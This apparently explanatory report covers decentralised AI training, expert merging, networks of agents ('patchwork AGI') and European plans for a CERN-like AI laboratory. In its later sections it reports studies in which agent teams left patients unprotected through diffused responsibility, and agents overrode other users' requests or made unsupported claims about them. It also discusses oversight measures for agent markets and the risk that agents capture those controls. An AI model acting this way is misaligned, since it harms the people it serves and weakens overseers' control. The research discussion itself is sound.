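An owner who wants to withdraw can have the expert and its row deleted without retraining. When the team removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed elsewhere. Deletion removes the owner's influence completely, provided the public model never saw the same text. But it works only on copies whose holders agree to delete the expert, so an owner who has let others publish the weights can't really take them back.

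Sharing an expert can also leak some of the text it was trained on. Shi and colleagues gave several models the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and checked whether they could continue them almost word for word. The public model, which was not trained on these documents, did so for 0.1% of them, the full FlexOlmo for 0.7%, and a separate model trained on the mathematics data for 1.6%. Even 0.7% would be too much for medical records. The team recommends that owners of sensitive data use differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much a model can reveal about any one record.

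One team acted as every contributor in these experiments, using data it could have pooled. The results are good evidence that the parts work together technically. The experiments didn't test whether rival hospitals or publishers would agree on who assembles the model or what each should be paid.

### Adding abilities to a finished model

FlexOlmo covers the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from plain text. Developers then teach the model to follow instructions and reason, and freezing the shared parts works badly in this later training. Morrison and colleagues, whose team overlaps with FlexOlmo's, suggest this is because new behaviour requires changes in attention, while new knowledge mostly fits in the feed-forward parts.

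Branch-Adapt-Route, a 2026 method, gradually unfreezes the shared parts while each expert is trained separately. It then averages the shared parts, keeps the experts separate and trains only the router, using 5% of the instruction data from every subject. This final stage takes far less compute than Branch-Train-MiX's, but the owners must again share some data.

The merged model, with experts in mathematics, code, tool use and safety, scored 49.1. An adapted version of Branch-Train-MiX scored 46.7, and a single model retrained on everything, with the long middle stage included, scored 50.5.

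The difference between 49.1 and 50.5 is small, but the two models differ more on individual abilities. The fully retrained model scored 59.6 on code, and the merged model scored 49.9. The merged model did better on safety, by 94.0 to 90.4, perhaps because nobody trained its safety expert on anything else afterwards. Mathematics and code scores held up well as the team added more experts, but the conversation score fell from 48.9 in the original model to 38.7 in the final one. Adding experts can therefore still weaken abilities that none of them specialises in.

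The method is most attractive to developers who keep adding subjects. Suppose training on one subject takes one unit of compute. Adding ten subjects one at a time, and retraining on all the subjects so far each time, takes 1 + 2 + … + 10, or 55 units. Training ten separate experts takes 10 units, plus the compute for the router. A developer who knows all ten subjects in advance saves little, because one joint run would also take about 10 units.

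### Training one model in many places

News reports often use "distributed training" for two different things. In FlexOlmo, groups train different parts of a model, and each group decides what its part learns. In the other kind, many computers train the same model with the same goal, and the distance between them is only an engineering problem.

The problem is that the computers normally compare notes after every training step. DiLoCo, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind, makes this much rarer:

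1. Each site receives a copy of the current model.
2. It trains the copy on its own share of the text for several hundred steps.
3. It works out how far each weight has moved.
4. The sites average these changes and apply them to the shared model, with some extra push in the direction of earlier rounds.
5. The sites start again from the new shared model.

With only one round and no extra push, this would be weight averaging. Repeating it keeps the copies from drifting too far apart, so their situation stays more like the example with (2.1, 1.9) and (1.9, 2.1) than the one with (−2, −2).

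A model with 10 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 160 billion bits, which would take 320 seconds to send over a connection of 500 million bits a second. Sending an update of that size after each of 500 training steps would take more than 44 hours, compared with less than six minutes to send one update after the 500th step.

In the original experiments, eight sites that synchronised every 500 steps reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same data and computing. The models were tiny, mostly with 150 million weights. Using later, less favourable results, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computing, and that 10,000 sites might need six times as much as one.

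Large companies also use the method. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush and colleagues let each site train at its own speed while a central program merges the updates that have arrived. The results matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion weights. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, the system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a conventional one. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the method has also been used to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States.

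One company ran all of this. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes such projects from community training runs that have no central control, and notes that several frontier models had already been trained across more than one data centre. A company may split training between sites because no single site can get enough electricity, as Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explains. Training a model at several sites therefore does not mean that control over it is distributed.

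### How large the community runs are

Without any of these techniques, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion weights) over home connections at 60 million bits a second would take about 5,000 years, by Epoch AI's calculation.

A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token. The figures below apply this estimate to four training runs and compare them with Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the most of any training run known to Epoch AI.

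| Run | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 8,000 times more |
| Consilience, first run (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1,700 times more |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1,000 times more |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 19,000 times more |

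In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe their training run as the largest of its kind. Participants computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates, so their chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1, which trained a much smaller model, reached 82%. The finished Covenant model scored a respectable 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This is slightly above the 65.6 of Meta's Llama 2 70B, but that model came out in 2023.

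Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data centre chips, could join Covenant-72B. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, and no more than 20 in any one round. Pluralis-8B was open to people with ordinary gaming hardware. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided the model into seven stages, so each of the 330 contributed machines held only a piece of it. Machines joined or left more than 1,200 times in 40 days, and the run was still 63% as efficient as a data centre.

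Epoch AI found that the largest community runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs grew about fivefold. If both trends held, the community runs would catch up about five and a half years after December 2025. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, mainly because gathering enough chips is hard. It compares today's networks with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, and with the Bitcoin network, and concludes that they could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. Neither of the 2026 runs in the table exceeds the range that Epoch AI had already given for 2025, so there is little sign yet of another 20-fold jump.

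### Power over the seed and the assembly

Training FlexOlmo's public model took three days on 512 high-end processors and used 20 times as much text as training each private expert. Few hospitals or universities could train such a model themselves. The owner of the shared starting model also chooses its size, design and training text, and everyone else has to build on those choices.

An expert works only with the seed model it was trained from. If the seed's owner releases a better one, the other groups must retrain their experts or fall behind, and if the owner stops releasing new ones, they are stuck with an ageing model. The owner can therefore steer the whole project without giving orders. This dependence is stronger than in the pooled robot data, where each laboratory's recordings would be just as useful for training a different model.

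If the owner publishes the seed's weights, other groups can keep using the current version whatever the owner does, and can build rival models from the same experts. But they still depend on the owner for the next version unless they pool money and computing power to train their own seed. They could do this while keeping their data and staff separate.

The person who assembles the parts has a different kind of power, because an expert that the router never chooses has no effect on the model's output. FlexOlmo's contributors could check for this by comparing the model's performance with and without their own expert. Without the other owners' parts, they could not easily check whether a different deduction or set of experts would have been better for them.

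Community runs also have gatekeepers. In Covenant-72B, a validator program tests whether each participant's update reduces the model's errors and selects which updates to include in each round. In Pluralis-8B, a single program, the Authorizer, admits machines and assigns them to stages, and Pluralis hosts the services that save and monitor the run. These checks keep out faulty or dishonest contributions, but whoever sets the rules could also use them to exclude people.

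The two projects differ most in what happens to the finished weights. Covenant-72B's developers released theirs under a licence that lets anyone use them. Pluralis wants each participant to hold only a fragment, so that people must keep using the network and its contributors can earn money from it. This would stop any one participant from taking the whole model, but it could also mean that nobody can withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for regulating AI assume that large training runs happen in a few data centres, where governments can find them. That assumption is already doubtful for models a thousand times smaller than those at the frontier.

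## General capability from networks of specialised agents

Merging separately trained experts still produces one model, which somebody has to assemble. General capability might instead come from many separate systems that pass work to one another, with no central builder. People have debated this possibility since long before it could be tested on AI agents.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one AI project could suddenly get far ahead of the rest of the world. Their posts were later collected in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought a small team with the right insights might do it. Hanson expected progress to come from many parts that different groups made and shared, so that no group would stay far ahead for long.

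Yudkowsky's case rested on AI that improves its own design, which he compared to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to less than one further improvement, progress dies out. Ten improvements that each lead to 0.9 others, for example, produce 100 in total. If each leads to 1.1 others, the total grows without limit, and the fiftieth round alone brings more than 1,000. The first project to exceed an average of one might get far ahead before anyone could copy it. Yudkowsky also pointed out that human brains closely resemble those of chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees got no share of what humans went on to achieve.

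Hanson answered with the case of Douglas Engelbart, whose team at SRI in the 1960s developed the mouse and an early form of hypertext. Engelbart planned to use his team's tools to build better tools, and those to build still better ones. The tools were excellent, but the team never outpaced the rest of the computer industry. Hanson thought this was typical, because most of what a toolmaker needs comes from outside. A group that makes five useful improvements a year has only those five if it works in secret, but it can draw on 250 if it shares with 49 similar groups.

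Neither prediction has held up well. Hanson admired Cyc, a store of common-sense facts that people entered by hand, and called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right architecture would be enough for human-level intelligence. Language models trained on raw data have since come much closer to human-level intelligence than Cyc has. But their developers needed huge budgets, text by millions of writers and years of published research, so they bear little resemblance to a small team with a secret insight. Developers' leads over one another have also been short. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within about a day of each other. This evidence doesn't settle what will happen once AI systems do most AI research, which is the situation Yudkowsky had in mind.

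### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out the most detailed version of the distributed view, which he called Comprehensive AI Services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). A service accepts a request, works on it with limited time and resources, and delivers a result. "Comprehensive" means that the services include developing new services. AI research could therefore speed itself up, as Yudkowsky expected, but it would do so the way an industry does, with people choosing what to build and no single agent rewriting itself.

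Drexler pictured tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service does well in one region, as a tile covers part of a floor. A router sends each request to the service that covers its region, much as the router in a mixture of experts chooses a sub-network. If no service covers a request, the development services build a new one. With enough services, a user could ask for almost anything in ordinary language and get a competent answer, though no single service would be general.

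The number of services needed could become a problem. If tasks differ in several independent ways, such as subject, language and length, and one service can cover a tenth of the range of each, then covering two such features takes 100 services and covering six takes a million. Real tasks cluster, so most of those services would never be used, but people expect a general system to handle unusual combinations of features.

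Drexler answered that broad systems can coordinate narrow ones. For example, a coordinator can send a Brazilian mining contract to a translator, a specialist in Brazilian law and a checker, then combine their work, so nobody needs a special service for translating such contracts. He compared this to human organisations, which design things that no employee could design alone. The coordinator needs broad knowledge of what the services do, but does not need their skills.

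### Why one agent might learn more

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed Drexler's report with him and remained sceptical of many of its conclusions. His clearest argument, in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), is that developers can train a system directly on a task if they can give it very many attempts with quick feedback, but they can't do this for running a company, because a chief executive's decisions may take years to show results. A system would have to apply what it learned from other tasks, as people do, since humans didn't evolve to run companies. If Ngo is right, some of the most valuable tasks can only be done by a system that is already fairly general.

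The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen had made a different argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Many people hoped to keep AI safe by limiting it to answering questions while humans took all the actions. Branwen argued that agents would beat such tools commercially because they act faster, and would learn better because they can choose what to look at next. For example, to find one cut-off point among 1,000, a learner that chooses its own questions can halve the range each time and finish in ten questions, while one that receives random examples may need hundreds.

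This is a strong argument for letting AI systems act, but a weaker one for building a single system, because a specialised service can choose its own experiments within its task, as many of today's agents do. Ngo's argument is a stronger objection to Drexler's view because it concerns what systems fail to learn when they are trained separately.

In a 2023 essay, *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler thought his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology had turned out very differently from anything he had anticipated. He has a point, since companies sell access to language models as a service, and users mostly give them bounded tasks and connect them to other software. But the models got their breadth from training on almost every subject together, which Drexler's tiles were supposed to make unnecessary.

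### Patchwork AGI

Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) revived the idea as a warning in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform, and argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that are not AGI individually. Safety researchers have mostly prepared for a single powerful model that its developer can test before release. A patchwork might go untested because no one would have set out to build it.

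Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a group of agents that can together produce a financial analysis, although none of them can do so alone. Agent A takes the request and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A combines everything in a summary.

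Agents from different makers can work this way only if they share an interface. B could reach a database of filings through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to each other. An agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills, its address and how to get permission to use it. Another agent reads the card, sends a task, receives progress updates and collects the result. It doesn't need information about which model did the work.

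Tomašev and colleagues think these protocols may matter as much as better agents. As long as connecting agents is expensive, the network stays sparse and its abilities grow slowly. If the cost falls close to zero, the network could become dense very quickly, and one better coordinating program might suddenly enable the existing agents to do much more together. A protocol does not make the agents competent, though, and C's card may list document analysis as a skill even if C regularly misreads tables.

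How would anyone know that a patchwork AGI had arrived? Tomašev and colleagues propose several signs:

- a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general
- the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete are becoming harder
- new combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability at a rising rate
- the record of who works with whom shows a stable, busy cluster forming, which they call an "intelligence core"

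They accept that there may be no clear moment when general capability arrives, and that people may supply some of the missing skills. The proposed comparison with members working alone is also hard to make fair, because each member would need the tools, time and computing power of the whole group. In the financial example, A could probably write the report itself if it had B's search tool and D's ability to run code, so the group's special ability would come from how its designer handed out the tools.

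### Are specialists really cheaper?

The economic case for a patchwork is that using a frontier model for every task would be wasteful. Businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough, and Tomašev and colleagues expect this demand to support countless specialised agents. They write that specialised models might still cost slightly less even if frontier models became much cheaper.

A small saving per task may not repay the cost of building a specialist. Suppose a general model costs 4 cents a task, a specialist costs 1 cent, and developing the specialist costs $30,000. The specialist pays for itself after a million tasks. If the general model's price falls to 2 cents, that rises to three million tasks. If the specialist's running cost also halves, the figure is two million, because the saving per task is half what it was and the development cost is unchanged.

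General models have been getting stronger and cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a stronger general model at a lower price than its predecessor, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Google's cheaper Flash models have also repeatedly caught up with its previous Pro models. A business that wants a cheap, adequate model can therefore often buy a small general one instead of paying to develop a specialist, and so can its competitors. Specialists should survive where the volume is enormous or where the general model lacks the right data, as with hurricane forecasts. The cost argument gives good reason to expect many models of different sizes, but little reason to expect a separate model for each subject.

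### When teams beat one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic test of agent teams so far. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent teams, the agents worked without contact and a program joined their answers. Centralised teams had a coordinator that assigned the work and checked the results. In decentralised teams, the agents debated each other directly. Hybrid teams had both a coordinator and some direct contact between agents.

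Every arrangement had the same instructions, tools and budget, which was about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. Equal budgets matter because a team often beats one agent simply by using more computing power. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change in that rate for each kind of team.

| Task | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
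| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% | – |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

Across all the tasks and team types, using a team made almost no difference on average (−0.3%). Financial analysis was the main exception. A single agent searched the news, then the filings, and tended to run out of budget before it had searched widely enough. A centralised team assigned news, filings and business operations to different agents and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 63.1%.

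Every team did worse than a single agent on the Minecraft task, in which each step depends on the one before. Hybrid teams came closest, scoring 39% lower. To make a stone wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. In a centralised team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third crafted the wall. Their messages to each other used tokens that the single agent spent on planning.

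Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain and the coordination overhead remains. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it doesn't always hold. In the workplace tasks, a single agent succeeded 63% of the time and decentralised teams still did slightly better. The evidence for the threshold also weakened when the researchers accounted for their 260 combinations of model, team and task coming from only six sets of tasks.

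Mistakes spread differently in each arrangement. Kim and colleagues used the agents' working records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures created. Compared with a single agent, the figure was 17.2 times for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised ones, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralised ones. A coordinator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer, but independent teams have nobody to do this.

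Independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents (on 63% of tasks on average, against 53%), so these figures don't mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Coordinators reduced some kinds of mistake more than others. Agents in independent teams left out something already established in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% in centralised teams. Misunderstandings and conflicting assignments were most common in hybrid teams, at 12.4%, probably because those teams had the most complicated rules.

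Coordination added substantial overhead even where it worked. Single agents took about 7 turns to finish, while centralised teams took about 28 and used about three times as many tokens for each success. Price comparisons between specialists and general models should include this overhead, because a specialist that needs a coordinator may have to be several times cheaper to save money.

The financial task closely resembles the example in *Distributional AGI Safety*, but its agents were not specialists. Agents on a team normally ran the same model with different instructions, so the large gain came from dividing the work, not from complementary skills. Kim and colleagues also tested 13 mixed-model teams on web research. With a coordinator, these teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Without one, they scored 2 points higher, mostly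 because of their stronger member. These teams still combined general models of different strengths and makers, so the experiments don't show how well a team of real specialists would do.

### A thousand copies of one model

The largest results of 2026 also came from teams of copies. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reported the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995 in a 129-page paper. Dozens of agents took 11 days to turn the argument into 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems.

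Every agent ran the same internal research model, which *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. *FLT* (Xena, 2026), a blog post by a mathematician who had been formalising a different proof of the theorem, also credits a single internal model. The parts separate from the model were the Lean checker and Prove2Me, a platform for organising the work. Prove2Me kept a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent could split a statement further or ask which pieces were ready to work on. Early attempts without Prove2Me failed because the agents lost track of what others had done.

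Anthropic then tried a much larger team with less help. It gave 1,000 agents, all running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, a list of 60 statements to prove, ending with the theorem itself. One agent led and the other 999 helped. Instead of Prove2Me, they used an ordinary database to claim tasks and share notes, for much the same purpose as Hearsay-II's blackboard. They finished in 28.7 hours, and their proof was one-seventh as long as the original. They used a third as many output tokens, about two billion, which would cost about $80,000 at the model's list price.

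The second team's experiment, which Martin calls a toy, shows that general-purpose tools are enough to keep a very large team working on one problem, at least when a computer can check every step. The improvement doesn't show that a thousand agents are better than dozens, or that the platform was unnecessary, because the second team had a newer model and started with the key definitions, a list of milestones and 47 lemmas from the first proof.

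The project is weak evidence for patchwork AGI because the model already had all the skills needed, and using a team of agents only let it do more work at once. Nobody has tested whether one agent could have finished the proof alone, given a thousand times as long. Control also remained centralised, since Anthropic owned the model, ran the machines, appointed the lead and could have stopped the work at any moment.

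Both Fermat teams also had much more computing power than Kim and colleagues allowed. Two billion tokens is about 400,000 times the 4,800 that Kim and colleagues budgeted, so the Fermat agents could exchange plenty of messages. On a tight budget, smaller teams make more sense. In software development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, while the total kept rising as teams grew.

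Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in teams of copies because agents that share a model are less likely to have conflicting aims. But copies also tend to make the same choice at the same time. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that shared a resource and could complete up to eight jobs. With one model, groups completed 6 jobs on average. Giving all nine agents the same number in their instructions lowered the average to 5.12, while giving each a different number raised it to 7.25. With another model, every agent chose the same option whatever its number. Small differences among agents can therefore help a team even when none is a specialist.

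### Safe parts, unsafe whole

A group of agents can do harm even if each member would behave well alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this by having agents, alone or in teams, write software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient.

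No software could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test had sepsis and the budget allowed treatment for only 14. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice. They compared one agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers who could not contact each other.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 1 to 5 points for the two weakest. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task, so the gap is not always larger for stronger models. A developer can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on other tasks.

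Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Agents with one module to write were less likely to run the finished system on real data, so they often never found out that it missed patients. Those that did find out were more likely to leave the problem alone because it lay outside their assignment. This behaviour is sensible in an employee with a narrow brief, and developers train models to stay within their instructions, but it meant that no agent took responsibility for the missed patients.

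Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. The most effective remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and appoint one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file. With both measures, every model's team was about as safe as a single agent. The researchers used only Anthropic's models, and they treated the single agent's choice as the right one, though a hospital with a fixed budget might disagree.

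Those agents all worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied users who shared something, such as a budget or a group food order, and compared one agent that served everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent. The single agent got better results for the group in all four simulated settings. In one, it fulfilled a particular request about twice as often as the teams did. In two settings, teams whose agents could not communicate failed completely.

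Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about them. The remedies depended on the setting. A leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget. Paliskara and colleagues report that, for food orders, it helped to make agents read their messages before ordering. Using one agent for everyone would require each user to trust it with private information and with deciding whose wishes come first, although it looks like the simplest solution. Rival companies would be unlikely to accept this small-scale form of central control.

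Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that agents cooperate well when they can use each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, and poorly when they meet as equals with their own goals and no hierarchy. Drexler's services should therefore work well together, since they take requests in this way, but cooperation should be harder in an open market where every agent has a different owner.

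### Who answers for the result

Suppose four companies supply the agents for the financial report, agent C misreads a filing, and a client loses money. D's maker can say that D's calculation was correct, and A's maker can say that A summarised what it received. C's maker may never have approved C for investment advice. Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues on a law journal's blog that lawmakers are designing liability rules for a single agent, while A2A and similar systems already join agents from different companies.

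Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from company law, which can hold a firm liable as a single body without first deciding which employee was at fault. That works because somebody registered the firm and it has assets to pay with. A group of agents that came together for one afternoon has neither, so they propose building the missing parts into the market where agents trade:

- Every agent has an identity that nobody can forge, tied to a legal owner, and a permanent log records its transactions.
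- An agent deposits a bond before it takes on risky work, and loses it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence.
- Agents pay for the harm they do to shared resources, for example through a higher fee for adding duplicate material to a common database.
- Automatic "circuit breakers" slow or stop trading when activity becomes abnormal.
- Agents reach the outside world only through monitored channels, and people approve consequential actions.

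Independent human overseers would watch for emerging intelligence cores and could intervene. Insurers would charge more for riskier agents, and limits on computing power would keep any one group from dominating. Tomašev and colleagues argue that such a market might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can see transactions between agents more easily than reasoning inside a model. This is true only while the agents stay in the market. An owner who finds the fees too high or the delays too long may prefer to connect agents over the open internet.

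The bonds also depend on detection. If cutting a corner is worth $100 to an agent's owner and the overseer catches one case in ten, the bond has to exceed $1,000 for honesty to be more profitable. Bonds that large could shut out small developers. Penalties of this kind would also have done little about the sepsis software, because none of the programmers was malicious and each had done its assigned job. The proposal to give every agent a registered role, with access only to what that role needs, might even make such failures more likely, since the safety lead succeeded because it could change everyone else's modules as well as its own.

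Someone has to run the identity register, logs and circuit breakers that these rules require. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this brings back some of the centralisation that a network was supposed to avoid, and that a powerful company, or the agents themselves, might take control of these systems. An operator that can cancel an agent's identity can shut the agent's owner out of the market, even if the operator has never built a model.

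## Europe's plans for a CERN for AI

Supporters of a "CERN for AI" would go further than central rules for agents and centralise the research itself. They propose that governments jointly fund one multinational laboratory, modelled on the European particle physics centre near Geneva. Since 2025, European governments have adopted several partial versions of the idea, the latest on 2 December 2026.

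### Marcus's international mission

Gary Marcus made an early case for such a laboratory in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck. Here's How to Move It Forward*, a *New York Times* article of July 2017. He argued that building a machine that could really read would require advances in parsing sentences, representing knowledge and working out what a text leaves unsaid. Each was a lifetime's work for a university laboratory. Google and Facebook had enough money, but pressure to deliver quarterly results led them to work on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. Marcus envied the physicists at CERN and proposed an international mission to teach machines to read and to make the results a public good.

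He gave examples of how stuck the field was. No machine could read reliably at the level of an 11-year-old, or summarise a story when asked. Driverless cars often needed human help, and robots fell over while opening doors.

Private companies have since solved most of these problems. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic read and summarise long documents, and Alphabet's Waymo carries paying passengers in driverless cars. Robots have improved less and still often fail at unfamiliar tasks.

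Marcus was right that the work needed far more money than a university laboratory had, but wrong about who would pay for it. Google researchers had published the Transformer about seven weeks before his article appeared. He mentioned OpenAI, then a non-profit with about 50 staff, only to point out that it was tiny compared with CERN. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm because it needed more money than donors were giving.

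Marcus expected machine reading to require many separate components. A mission built around those components might have assigned parsing, knowledge and inference to different teams, much as DARPA divided up Strategic Computing. Language models instead learned all three together by predicting text. A public mission might still have succeeded, but it would have had to drop its original plan fairly early. Marcus's worry about ownership has proved more accurate, because a few companies own the strongest models.

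### What made CERN work

The computer scientists Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who helped found a European network of AI laboratories, have long campaigned for a CERN for AI. They credit CERN's success to six features:

- **A treaty.** Twelve states signed CERN's convention in 1953. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983, and the laboratory carried on without it.
- **Independence.** CERN has its own legal status and its own director, so it is not a branch of any national ministry.
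- **Stable public money.** Each member pays a share based on its national income, which lets CERN plan machines that take decades to build and use.
- **One site.** Researchers share equipment that no member would have built alone.
- **Shared governance.** Each member state has one vote on the council and can send two delegates, usually an official and a scientist.
- **Circulating staff.** Most of the researchers work for universities elsewhere and come to CERN for particular experiments.

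The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, also treats CERN as a strong precedent for sharing resources. Its *Frontier AI initiative* cites the more than 100 nationalities among CERN's researchers, and suggests that mixed teams make it easier to move money to the best projects without disputes between countries.

CERN's research is less centralised than its accelerator. Two large collaborations, ATLAS and CMS, built separate detectors on the same ring, and each found the Higgs boson in 2012 without relying on the other's data. Around 170 computing centres in more than 40 countries process the results.

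### Where the analogy is weak

CERN needs one site mainly because of its accelerator, a 27-kilometre ring that 27 separate one-kilometre tunnels could not replace. AI has no equivalent instrument. A laboratory can buy almost any number of chips or rent them by the hour, and methods such as DiLoCo let it train one model at several distant sites. Some experiments still need thousands of chips, so pooling makes sense, but the chips need not be in one place. They also go out of date much faster than an accelerator, so an AI laboratory would have to keep replacing its main equipment.

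CERN had no commercial rivals in the search for new particles when governments founded it, but a public AI laboratory would compete with some of the richest companies in the world for chips and researchers. Its visiting researchers could also leave for a company that pays much more and keeps its best results secret, whereas most of CERN's visiting physicists return to universities and continue publishing.

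Physicists also had a clearer target. They had predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and knew what evidence would count as finding it. The European plan that CFG discusses aims for models that are more capable, more reliable and better aligned with European values. CFG accepts that these aims need narrowing and recommends concentrating on systems that people can interpret and control, and that work reliably in unfamiliar conditions. There is still no agreed way to tell when these narrower aims have been met.

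The greatest difference from CERN may be the risk of misuse. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. A capable AI model can help with cyberattacks as well as medical research, which is why some proposals for international AGI projects restrict access. CFG wants a European laboratory to do security-sensitive research in-house and warns that spies would target it. A laboratory that followed this advice could not be as open as CERN.

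### The €35 billion design

*Building CERN for AI* (CFG, 2025) sets out the most ambitious European plan, at a cost of about €35 billion over three years. That is nearly €12 billion a year, roughly nine times what CERN's members pay annually.

The laboratory would pursue several research approaches at once, which partly answers the objection that a single public laboratory might put all its resources into one approach that proves wrong. Europe had similar trouble with the Human Brain Project, which had a planned budget of about €1 billion. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists threatened to boycott it, partly because they thought its leaders had made its aims too narrow. CFG's budget would give five equally funded approaches more than €2 billion a year each, enough for large experiments.

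Funding several projects as separate bets is useful only if someone can stop the failing ones. Under a consensus rule, a government could block the closure of a weak project that employed its researchers. If 27 countries all had to agree, and each independently had a 5% chance of objecting to a given decision, only about 25% of decisions would pass, even though a majority would support nearly all of them.

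CFG therefore advises against consensus and wants boards with both technical and political members. CERN's convention already lets its council take most decisions by simple majority. Even with majority voting, though, a board that moves money quickly may cut a good idea too soon because, as CFG notes, some projects take longer than others to show results.

### A virtual institute and two contests

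No European government has adopted the full design. The first scheme to go ahead, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), has no central laboratory. The European Commission launched it in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* describes it as a distributed network. Jones (2025), in *Europe funds AI science institute to close gap with US and China*, calls it a digital hub through which companies and countries can get computing power, researchers, funding and data.

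Researchers in RAISE stay in their existing institutes. The aims Jones lists, such as better cancer treatments and disaster forecasts, also suit specialised components. RAISE could reduce duplicated work and help small groups get access to large computers, but it isn't mainly an attempt to build a general-purpose system.

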